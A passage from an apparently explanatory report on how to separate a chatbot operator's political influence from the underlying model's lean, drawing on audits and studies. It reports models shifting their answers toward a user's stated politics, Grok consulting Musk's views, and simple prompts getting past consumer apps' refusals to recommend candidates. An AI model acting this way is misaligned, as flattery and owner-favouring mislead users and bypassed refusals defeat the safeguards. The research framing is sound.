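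Neutral text of equal length controls for prompt length, as in the DeepSeek test by Bućan and colleagues. An auditor can also keep the operator's non-political lines and replace only the political ones. The choice of reference prompt matters when formatting affects slant. In the LessWrong replication, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers more than twice as often under the Washington Post's non-political prompt as without any prompt. An auditor using an empty reference prompt would attribute that whole difference to the operator, while one who kept the formatting lines would attribute none of it. Only the smaller number is evidence about the political instructions, though an operator's critics may want the larger one because users see the slanted answers whatever caused them.

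An auditor who uses the operator's previous prompt as the reference doesn't need to decide what the absence of instructions means. But small changes can add up unnoticed. If an operator edits its prompt ten times and each edit moves the answers 2 points to the right, the total shift is 20 points, although no comparison between consecutive versions would show more than 2.

#### Using the pretrained model

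An auditor who uses the pretrained model as her reference changes the model as well as the prompt. Her result then includes the effect of assistant training:

product − pretrained = (product − underlying) + (underlying − pretrained)

Suppose the pretrained model scores −10, the underlying model −30 and the product −10. The product and the pretrained model have the same score, even though assistant training moved the answers 20 points to the left and the operator moved them 20 points back. A comparison with the pretrained model can help explain where the underlying model's lean came from, but it does not measure the operator effect.

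The two scores may not be comparable either, because the auditor has to give the pretrained model sentence openings instead of questions, as Tam did. Part of the difference could then come from the change in format.

#### When the developer is also the operator

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all run chatbots on their own models. For these products, the operator effect separates how the company trained the model from what instructions the same company wrote. The split still shows whether a new system prompt could correct a lean, but it no longer shows which company is responsible.

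A company that trains its own model can move an effect from its instructions into its training. Suppose its model scores −30 and its system prompt moves the answers 40 points to the right, so the product scores +10. The company then trains a new model that scores +10 on its own and deletes the political instructions. The operator effect falls from 40 points to zero, but the product still scores +10. An auditor who wants to measure the company's total influence should also report the product's score and the baseline lean, and compare the baseline with that of the previous model.

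### Where to put the zero

The baseline lean has meaning only relative to a zero point on the scale, and researchers have used at least five kinds. Any of them can move even if the chatbot does not change.

| Scale zero | A neutral answer | What can move the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of Congress | Falls midway between the two parties' legislators | An election |
| Median voter | Has as many voters to its left as to its right | A change in public opinion |
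| Party positions | Is equally close to the chosen parties | New party programmes, or a different choice of parties |
| Equal space | Treats both sides equally fully | A different view of which positions count as a side |
| Users of both parties | Seems unslanted to Democrats and to Republicans | A different group of raters |

The same models can look different when compared with Congress than when compared with voters. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had 31 models vote on 495 bills from the Congress of 2023–24, then placed models and legislators on one map according to how often they voted alike. On the main dimension, which separates the parties, the models fell in the middle. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice, the median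 model was more liberal than 86% of the Democrats in Congress.

Aldahoul and colleagues also gave the models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. On the resulting scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Even the most conservative models scored only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, and to the left of the average woman. The models therefore looked left-leaning compared with voters, although they looked moderate compared with legislators.

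The choice of zero may not explain all of this difference. The bills and the survey covered different subjects, and the prompts told the models to answer as a member of the House of Representatives in one test and as a voter in the other. To isolate the effect of the zero, a researcher would have to keep the questions and the prompt fixed. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that many models gave very liberal answers on some topics and very conservative answers on others, so a score near zero does not mean that each answer is moderate.

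Equal space avoids measuring anyone's politics, but it can reward saying nothing. From 1949 to 1987, a US rule called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems recounts that many people believe the rule led stations to avoid such issues altogether. A chatbot that refuses every political question also gives both sides equal space, so equal space means little without the refusal rate.

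Users' perceptions may not give a single zero point, because Republicans see more left-wing slant than Democrats do in the same answers. The auditor can average the two groups' perceptions or require that neither group sees a slant, but some questions may have no answer that meets the stricter standard.

Political quizzes also have a zero point, which researchers often adopt without discussion. Nobody has shown that the centre of the Political Compass, a quiz from 2001, matches the average position of any country's population. A score left of that centre therefore does not establish that a chatbot is left of the public.

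### A national zero: Sweden in 2026

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties before the country's September 2026 election. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 proposals from popular online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of its own. It combined each proposal with each of 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post, in three versions: one with no stated direction, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total, all in Swedish.

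Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The researchers have not finished checking these grades against human judgments. For each proposal, they averaged the grades of the texts written without a stated direction. The quizzes supplied the parties' positions, on a scale from complete agreement (+2) to complete disagreement (−2) with no neutral option.

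Grok's texts on a third legal gender, for example, averaged −0.46, which is mildly against, while the other five models averaged +0.83. In Sweden, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party fully supported the proposal, but the Social Democrats, the largest party of the left, fully opposed it, as did three parties on the right. In the US, opposition to a third legal gender would probably count as a right-wing position.

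Bruinsma and colleagues then averaged the distance between each model and each party over the 97 quiz proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as usually near the middle of Swedish politics.

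That middle depends on which parties define it. One could put the zero halfway between the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the leading parties of the two blocs, or halfway between the Left Party and the Sweden Democrats, the outermost parties. The table gives each model's distance to the left-hand party minus its distance to the right-hand one, so a negative number means the model is closer to the left-hand party.

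| Model | Zero between Social Democrats and Moderates | Zero between Left Party and Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| GPT | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Grok | 0.00 | +0.35 |

With the first zero, five models lean slightly left and Grok is in the centre. With the second, Grok leans right and the others are close to the centre. The underlying differences are not significant, so the table is better for showing how the choice of zero affects the results than for ranking the models.

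The distances also make a balanced model look closer to parties with milder positions. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, while every party scores at least 1 in one direction or the other. The model's distance to a party would depend only on how strong the party's positions are. A party with strong positions on half the proposals would be 1.5 points away, and one with strong positions on 80% would be 1.8 points away, whether they were on the left or the right. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

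The models also tended to support whatever proposal they received. When the prompt gave no direction, none wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The five models that favoured a third legal gender also favoured repealing the Gender Recognition Act, by an average of 0.79, although the two proposals are politically opposed. One of the study's examples of a prompt without a direction is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. A party that agrees with more of the proposals as worded will therefore look closer to the models.

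Grok's differences from the others are harder to explain this way, because all the models received the same prompts. Grok supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, with a score of +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. It also argued against a third legal gender and for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so its positions were consistently conservative. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service for programmers, rather than through the companies' own chatbots. These differences therefore probably come from the underlying model and not from the instructions in the public version of Grok.

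The Swedish team took its writing tasks from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), which placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in its US test. Bruinsma and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Swedish result partly to Sweden's politics, which are generally further left. The two tests also differ in issues, language and party system. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that models given a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election came out at or to the left of the centre.

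### Asking the model to be centrist

The results in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an auditor would hide much of the lean she wants to measure if she told the model to answer as a centrist and used the resulting score as her zero.

In one study, eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families answered the Political Compass in 14 languages, with varying instructions, answer formats and option orders. Each model answered without a persona, as a centrist, and as a supporter of each of the four corners of the compass. The centrist answers stayed close to those given without a persona.

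Debevc and colleagues report how often the largest Gemma model chose a "strongly" option and how often its answers leaned left on economic questions or libertarian on social ones. Random answers would lean that way 50% of the time.

| Gemma 3 27B | Default | Told to be centrist |
|---|---|---|
| Strong answers, economic questions | 61% | 21% |
| Strong answers, social questions | 57% | 26% |
| Answers pointing left, economic questions | 71% | 64% |
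| Answers pointing libertarian, social questions | 70% | 71% |

The centrist instruction made the answers milder but mostly didn't change their direction. The default model's economic answers lean left by 21 percentage points when measured from chance, but by only 7 when measured from the model's own centrist answers. The lean on social questions disappears when measured from the centrist answers.

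Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat their default position as centrist. The models may instead treat "centrist" as an instruction to avoid strong words. Either way, the centrist score depends on the model under test, so it can't serve as a common zero point for several models. The centrist prompt can still serve as a reference if the auditor wants to know how an operator's instructions differ from an instruction to be centrist. The study tested small and medium-sized open models on a quiz, and the largest commercial models might respond differently.

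The smallest Gemma model shows another problem with scores near zero. Its answers pointed in the expected direction about 50% of the time under every persona, as random answers would. It scored at the centre of the compass because it barely responded to the content of the questions. Before calling a model neutral, an auditor should check that a left-wing or right-wing persona shifts its score.

### Can an aligned model be neutral?

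Some researchers doubt that developers should aim for a political centre at all. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, as developers usually do, necessarily makes it lean left.

Part of Hagendorff's argument is that developers train models to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which matches the left's emphasis on preventing harm and ensuring fairness. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines mostly leave out. Hagendorff also cites research that links left-wing governments with lower inequality and better public health.

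The other part concerns honesty. An honest model accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff cites a study in which training models to be more truthful also moved them to the left. On this view, developers could remove the lean only by making their models less honest or more harmful. Hagendorff therefore thinks researchers who call the lean a "bias" are arguing against alignment itself.

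The argument about harm is weakened by the fact that both sides of most political disputes claim to be preventing it. Opponents of abortion believe it harms a child, and supporters of strict policing want to protect victims of crime. A developer's instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle whose account is right. Counting lower inequality as a better outcome is also a value judgment that left and right dispute. Hagendorff's evidence may explain why current training methods produce a left-leaning model, but it doesn't show that every harmless model must lean left.

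The argument about honesty is stronger, but it applies only to questions of fact. A distinction Hall draws in Free Systems can serve as a reply, though it doesn't address Hagendorff directly. Hall argues that a model should state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming, but explain the main positions and trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values. As an example of neutrality taken too far, Hall cites a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the matter for each person to decide.

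Hall's survey also gives some reason to doubt that the lean is inevitable. Google trains Gemini to be helpful and harmless too, yet Gemini was the only major model whose answers to questions about values did not seem noticeably left-leaning to Americans. Hagendorff could reply that Gemini achieves this by being vague where it should take a stand. Testing that would require measuring both the accuracy and the slant of the same model's answers.

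An auditor can do this by keeping two sets of questions, one to test accuracy ("Do human activities warm the climate?") and one to test balance ("Should the government tax carbon emissions?"). Suppose an operator's instructions make the model deny well-established findings, which moves its answers to 20 factual questions 30 points to the right, but leave its answers to 40 value questions unchanged. The average operator effect over all 60 questions is 10 points, which looks like a mild political shift. Reporting the two sets separately would show that the instructions had made the model inaccurate.

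Sorting the questions takes judgment, and Hall concedes that deciding which evidence is settled is extremely difficult. For instance, whether rent control reduces the housing supply is a factual question, but whether a city should adopt it also depends on how much weight one gives to current tenants. The auditor should publish her classification so that others can recalculate the results with their own.

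### The US federal rules

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out two principles for the models the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

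Truth-seeking can be measured against the facts, but the order states no zero for neutrality and does not mention Congress, the median voter or equal space for the parties. It prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This rule is closer to a reference prompt than to a zero on a scale, because it concerns what somebody deliberately added. A lean that a model picked up from its training text by accident would not break the rule, although it could still conflict with the requirement to be neutral.

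The exception also makes disclosure important. An official who asks for a one-sided speech may receive one. The order tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let sellers meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. One operator could therefore meet that requirement by disclosing instructions with a large political effect, while another broke the rule by hiding instructions with a small effect. It is unclear how far disclosure would excuse an openly partisan product, since the order still requires neutral, nonpartisan tools.

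OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Every agency that buys a language model must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report problems. Agencies that decide they need more information may also request system prompts and the results of bias tests. OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which implies that zero slant means equal treatment, but agencies don't have to use that reference point.

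OMB also recognises that the seller is often not the developer. Agencies may ask a reseller to disclose any system prompts, further training or filters that it has added. Such disclosure would give an auditor the operator's text, but OMB does not require anyone to run the model with and without it. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own products. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued instructions for applying the guidance to its contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

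The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for other agencies, has since moved away from the order's wording in its own contract clause. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations had urged it to remove the "unbiased AI principles", calling them ill-defined. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version that took effect on October 19, 2026 mostly does so. That version also drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to give accurate and objective answers, which covers both training and instructions. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow, so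 the wording may change again.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's answers. For an edited system prompt, the natural reference is the previous prompt, but the contractor also needs a zero point on the political scale to decide whether bias has increased. Suppose the zero point is the centre of Congress and an edit moves a product from −5 to +10. The product is now 10 points from zero instead of 5, so the contractor might have to report the edit. If the zero point is instead the median voter, at +15 on the same scale, the edit reduces the product's distance from 20 points to 5, and there is no increase to report.

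## What can make the measured split wrong

Subtracting the reference score from the product's score removes any error that is the same in both runs. If a grader places every answer 10 points too far left, the measured operator effect is still correct. Other errors remain because they affect one run more than the other, or because the test differs from the way people use the product.

### Answers depend on who seems to be asking

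Most audits send a model a political question without saying who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested what happens when the asker states her politics. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and Pew's opinion surveys.

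On each of the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, each model's answer was compared with the answers of both parties' respondents to see which it was closer to. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Introduction before the question | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
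| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to adapt its answers to the user. In their view, models treat an unidentified asker as someone who expects left-leaning answers, so a conservative introduction changes their answers far more than a progressive one, which has little effect.

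One thing that can make the split wrong is that the models moved about eight times as far to the right for the conservative as they moved to the left for the progressive. On average, the conservative introduction reduced the distance between the models' answers and those of Republican respondents by 0.081, while the progressive one reduced the distance to Democratic respondents' answers by only 0.010.

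A ceiling effect could produce the same imbalance. Suppose 80% of Democrats answer "yes" to a question and the model already answers "yes". The model can't move any closer to the Democrats, because "yes" is the closest single answer to an 80–20 split, but it can still move a long way towards the Republicans. The model's answers to most of the 500 questions started on the Democratic side, so the progressive introduction could do little to move them closer to the Democrats.

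Taking the middle of each range in the table as a rough average, the share closer to Democrats started at 73.5%, so it could rise by at most 26.5 points or fall by at most 73.5. The progressive introduction raised it by 15.5 points, or 58% of the possible rise. The conservative introduction lowered it by 45 points, or 61% of the possible fall. As a share of the possible change, the two introductions had about the same effect, so the imbalance in raw points is weak evidence about who the models assume is asking by default.

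Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They use this as evidence against the idea that models resist conservative cues. But they acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, and the correlation is based on only six models.

For more direct evidence, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time when the asker had no introduction, 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive, and 19% when introduced as a conservative. However, a model may just name the answer it was going to give anyway. When Törnberg and Schimmel instead had the models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar person. The models placed that person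 at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

If the model leans mostly because it imagines a researcher is asking, a different asker with no stated politics should remove much of the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel tested a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" as askers on the 30 most divisive questions. The largest average shift was 0.035 away from the Democrats, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican asker. The test isn't decisive, because two of the three askers still said they were answering a survey, but it suggests that most of the default lean does not depend on a progressive asker.

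The finding that answers change with the asker is much better supported than the explanation for the imbalance. Some of the change may come from the prompt's wording, though. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. But in *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, even though the users never stated their ideology.

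#### When the operator describes the audience

An operator can shift a chatbot's answers by describing its customers, without giving any political instruction. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) added a description of the user to the system prompt, based on one of the nine groups in Pew's political typology. All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with that group. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the two most responsive models shifted by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

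Suppose a magazine's chatbot has one relevant instruction, "You answer questions from readers of a conservative magazine". An auditor might get these scores:

| Asker | Reference prompt | Magazine's prompt | Operator effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| States no politics | −30 | −5 | +25 |
| Says she is conservative | −2 | +3 | +5 |

The prompt adds little for the second asker because she has already supplied the same information. If 80% of the magazine's users make their conservatism obvious (a 5-point effect) and the rest reveal nothing (a 25-point effect), the average effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points. An audit that uses only anonymous questions would report 25 points.

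Results from Fu and colleagues make this overlap plausible. When a model received both a description of the user and her opinion, its answers moved by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, depending on the model. The two effects measured separately add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. But the overlap may be limited to information about the user. When Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona, it changed where the answers started but barely changed how far a user could move them. An operator that assigns its chatbot a viewpoint may therefore have about the same effect on every user, while the effect of describing its audience may vary from user to user.

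The auditor can also underestimate the operator's effect, because anonymous questions may not reveal an instruction to adapt to each user's politics. To catch both errors, she should repeat the comparison with several kinds of user and weight the results by each kind's share of the product's users. She can also run a prompt that contains only the operator's description of its audience. The operator is still responsible for that prompt's effect, but the auditor shouldn't attribute it to the explicitly political lines in the full prompt.

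### Wording and forced choices

The phrasing of a question and a multiple-choice format can each change a model's apparent politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2024) showed this for the Political Compass. According to a summary of that work in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), models' answers flipped when the researchers forced them to choose an option, and changed again with small rewordings or in open-ended answers.

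Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built this variation into their test. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of public attitudes. Each statement had three versions: the original, a paraphrase and one that expressed the opposite political view. They presented each version in ten ways, such as with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" or with no introduction, which made 30 variations per statement. Eleven models answered each variation three times, giving 88,110 answers.

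Their score also corrects for models that tend to agree with everything. For the left-wing statements, let L be the share the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and let R be the same for the right-wing statements. The score is

(R − L) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has L = 0.6. If it agrees with 60% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 40%, then R = 0.2 and its score is −0.2. A model that agrees with every statement scores zero.

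Prompt wording mattered most for pretrained models. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked for its opinion, but far to the right when the prompt was "Please respond to the provided statement". The assistant-trained version scored left with that second wording. An auditor who used only the second wording would therefore conclude that assistant training had moved the model a long way left, but would find a much smaller shift if they asked for its opinion. Scores varied less with wording for most assistant-trained models, but not for GPT-3.5. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores more than the other wordings did, in no consistent direction.

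An auditor who uses the same wording in both runs removes part of this error. The rest remains if the operator's instructions change how the model handles the format. The Political Compass is an example, because Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreement is right-wing, 20 where it is left-wing and 6 with no clear direction. If each right-wing answer counts as +1 and each left-wing answer as −1, a model that agrees with everything scores

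(36 − 20) / 62 = 0.26

to the right. One that agrees with half the statements in each group scores zero. Now suppose an operator tells its chatbot to be warm and supportive, and this raises agreement from 50% to 75% across all the statements. The score moves 0.13 to the right, although the instruction favours neither side. On a quiz where agreement is more often left-wing, the same instruction would appear to move the model left.

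The auditor can avoid this by balancing the direction of the statements and letting the model answer in its own words. She should also calculate the operator effect separately for each wording. If five wordings give effects between 17 and 22 points, the result is reliable, but if the effects range from −5 to 40, the average is a poor predictor of how the chatbot will respond to real users, who choose their own words.

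Varying the temperature is a poor substitute for varying the wording. Kamal and colleagues found that temperature and similar settings had little effect on four small open models' scores, while the phrasing of the prompt often had a strong effect. Further training also changed the scores, and non-political text did so about as often as political text. An operator that retrains a model to summarise documents might therefore change its quiz results by accident. The auditor would need to include the original model in the comparison to detect this.

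### The developer interface is not the product

Many auditors send questions through an API, the interface programmers use, because it lets them control the prompt. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used this method to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races. It instructed the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question.

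According to Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), OpenAI replied that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Meta made the same objection when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested its Llama 2 model on election questions, saying that its own chatbot mostly directed people to state election authorities. The objection is fair if an audit claims to describe the consumer product, but API results still matter because other companies build products on the same models. Parikh also found that when simple prompts got round the apps' refusals, the recommendations largely matched those from the API.

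An auditor who wants to split a product's slant usually has to rebuild the product through the API by adding the operator's system prompt. Anything she leaves out will be missing from her estimate. She can check for this by asking the same questions in the real product:

product − reference = (rebuilt product − reference) + (product − rebuilt product)

If the reference scores −30, the rebuilt product −18 and the real product −10, the known instructions account for 12 points. The researcher should report the other 8 as unexplained, because they come from something she hasn't reproduced, such as an unpublished instruction, a different model version or a search tool. This gap could also have the opposite sign, in which case the rebuilt version would overstate the operator's influence.

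The reference run may also contain hidden instructions. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Convovo researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of their Grok requests. If the developer adds the same instructions to both runs, their effect cancels out when the auditor compares the runs, and the auditor will attribute it to the underlying model. For a company that deploys its own model, this understates the operator effect if the hidden instructions push in the same direction as the visible ones.

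#### Search

Turning search off makes two runs easier to compare, but it can remove the behaviour under study. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. This test changed two things at once, so it doesn't prove that the missing search caused the refusals. But in a smaller test that Begeek describes, Grok also refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

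An auditor who turned search off in both runs would have few Grok recommendations to compare. If she gave both runs the same search results, she would miss any effect of the operator's instructions on what the model searches for. She can measure that effect by running the comparison once with fixed results and once with live search. If the operator effect is 8 points with fixed results and 20 with live search, about 12 points come through the choice and use of sources. She should run the two prompts at nearly the same time, so that changes in the news affect both.

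#### Memory: the Princeton field audit

A blank API request also lacks the user's history. To measure how that history affects answers, a Princeton University team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine during the last days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent questions about the Senate candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for through the participants' own accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

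ChatGPT answered every question four times on each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without being told which had used memory. Repeating each question under the same setting measures how much the answers vary by chance. If two answers under the same setting typically differed by 0.5 points, and answers under different settings differed by 0.6, memory would account for only the extra 0.1.

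The actual excess was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or about 3 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such an endorsement, both with memory on.

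*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. They call the analysis preliminary.

The effect is much smaller than the shifts Törnberg and Schimmel produced by stating the asker's party. The tests used different questions and scales, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but a few political hints in a user's history are probably a much weaker cue than "As a conservative Republican". The Princeton comparison may also miss some personalisation, because even with memory off, a model often receives the user's name, approximate location and information about how she uses the product.

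If a product had equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users and its answers shifted equally far towards each user's party, the shifts would cancel in the average. Testing with a blank account would then give about the right average slant but not show the differences between users. If all the users were Republicans and got the same shift as the Princeton participants, the test would place the product about 3 points too far left.

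The audit measures memory's effect on ChatGPT's answers rather than the operator's effect, because OpenAI's standing instructions were presumably present in all four answers. An auditor can combine the two approaches by using volunteers' accounts to measure the product and the API to test the operator's instructions. She should list memory separately, because it mixes the operator's influence with the user's.

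### When Grok looked up Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this by asking it who it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

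The published system prompt did not mention Musk's views and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. An auditor who saw only the answers might have blamed a secret instruction. Willison thought one was unlikely, because Grok readily repeated its system prompt and search tool instructions, and neither told it to consult Musk.

Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because its prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. One line of its reasoning, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, fits this account: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok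 ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

xAI gave much the same explanation. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its answer, and xAI had an interest in presenting the behaviour as an accident. Training could also have rewarded answers that matched Musk's views, which would produce the same searches. None of the published evidence rules this out. Both explanations place at least part of the cause in the underlying model, although the line about xAI may have triggered it.

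The measured split would depend on how the auditor set up the test:

| Set-up | Where the searches for Musk's views appear | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Search off in both runs | In neither run | There is no effect |
| Search on, and the model identifies as Grok only when the prompt says so | Only under xAI's prompt | xAI's instructions cause the slant |
| Search on, and the model identifies as Grok without being told | In both runs | The underlying model causes the slant |

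To tell these cases apart, the auditor should record the model's searches and test the line that names the model and its developer separately from the rest of the prompt. If the searches stop when she removes that line, she has found the trigger, but not an instruction to favour Musk. She could also change the developer's name in that line to see whether the model then searches for the views of the other company's owner, which would support Willison's explanation.

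xAI's first remedy was to change the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on July 13 a comment in the prompt said a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". By July 15, xAI had added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

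A corrective instruction like this can reverse the sign of the operator effect. Suppose searching for Musk's views moves a model's answers 20 points to the right, and the new line stops the searching. An auditor who compares the prompt with and without that line will find that it moves the answers 20 points to the left. The measurement is correct, but it would be wrong to infer that xAI wants Grok to lean left. The auditor would need to see the baseline lean as well as the operator effect to recognize that the company was counteracting its own model. Another company that deployed the model with its own prompt might still get the original behaviour.

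### Graders with their own lean

Khetan and Khetan checked their three grading models, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on one clearly left-wing, one clearly right-wing and one balanced answer. The scale runs from −100 to 100.

| Test answer | Average score | Distance from the balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 50.1 left | 34.6 |
| Balanced | 15.5 left | |
| Right-wing | 62.3 right | 77.8 |

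The 15.5-point error on the balanced answer would cancel out of an operator effect if it were the same for every answer, but the unequal distances from the balanced answer to the left-wing and right-wing answers would not. If those two answers were equally partisan, the graders counted a move to the right as more than twice as large as an equal move to the left. They would exaggerate the effect of an operator that pushes balanced answers to the right and understate that of one that pushes them to the left.

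An auditor can correct for this by stretching the two halves of the scale separately. Suppose she wants the balanced answer to score 0 and the two partisan answers −50 and +50. If the graders score the reference run at −30 and the product at +20, the corrected scores are

reference: 50 × (−30 + 15.5) / 34.6 = −21

product: 50 × (20 + 15.5) / 77.8 = +23

This correction lowers the operator effect from 50 points to 44. Its accuracy depends on the test answers, and Khetan and Khetan used just one of each kind. An auditor would need many answers on different topics, and people from both parties to confirm that the left-wing and right-wing ones are equally partisan.

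Using several graders does not remove a lean they share. Khetan and Khetan chose graders from across the range of political leans they had observed, yet the three scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Graders can also agree less about changes in slant than about slant itself. In Fu and colleagues' study, three graders' rankings of models' ordinary answers had correlations of at least 0.91, but the correlations for shifts caused by a user's identity and opinion together ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. An operator effect is also a shift, so high agreement on individual scores is not enough to show that graders measure it well.

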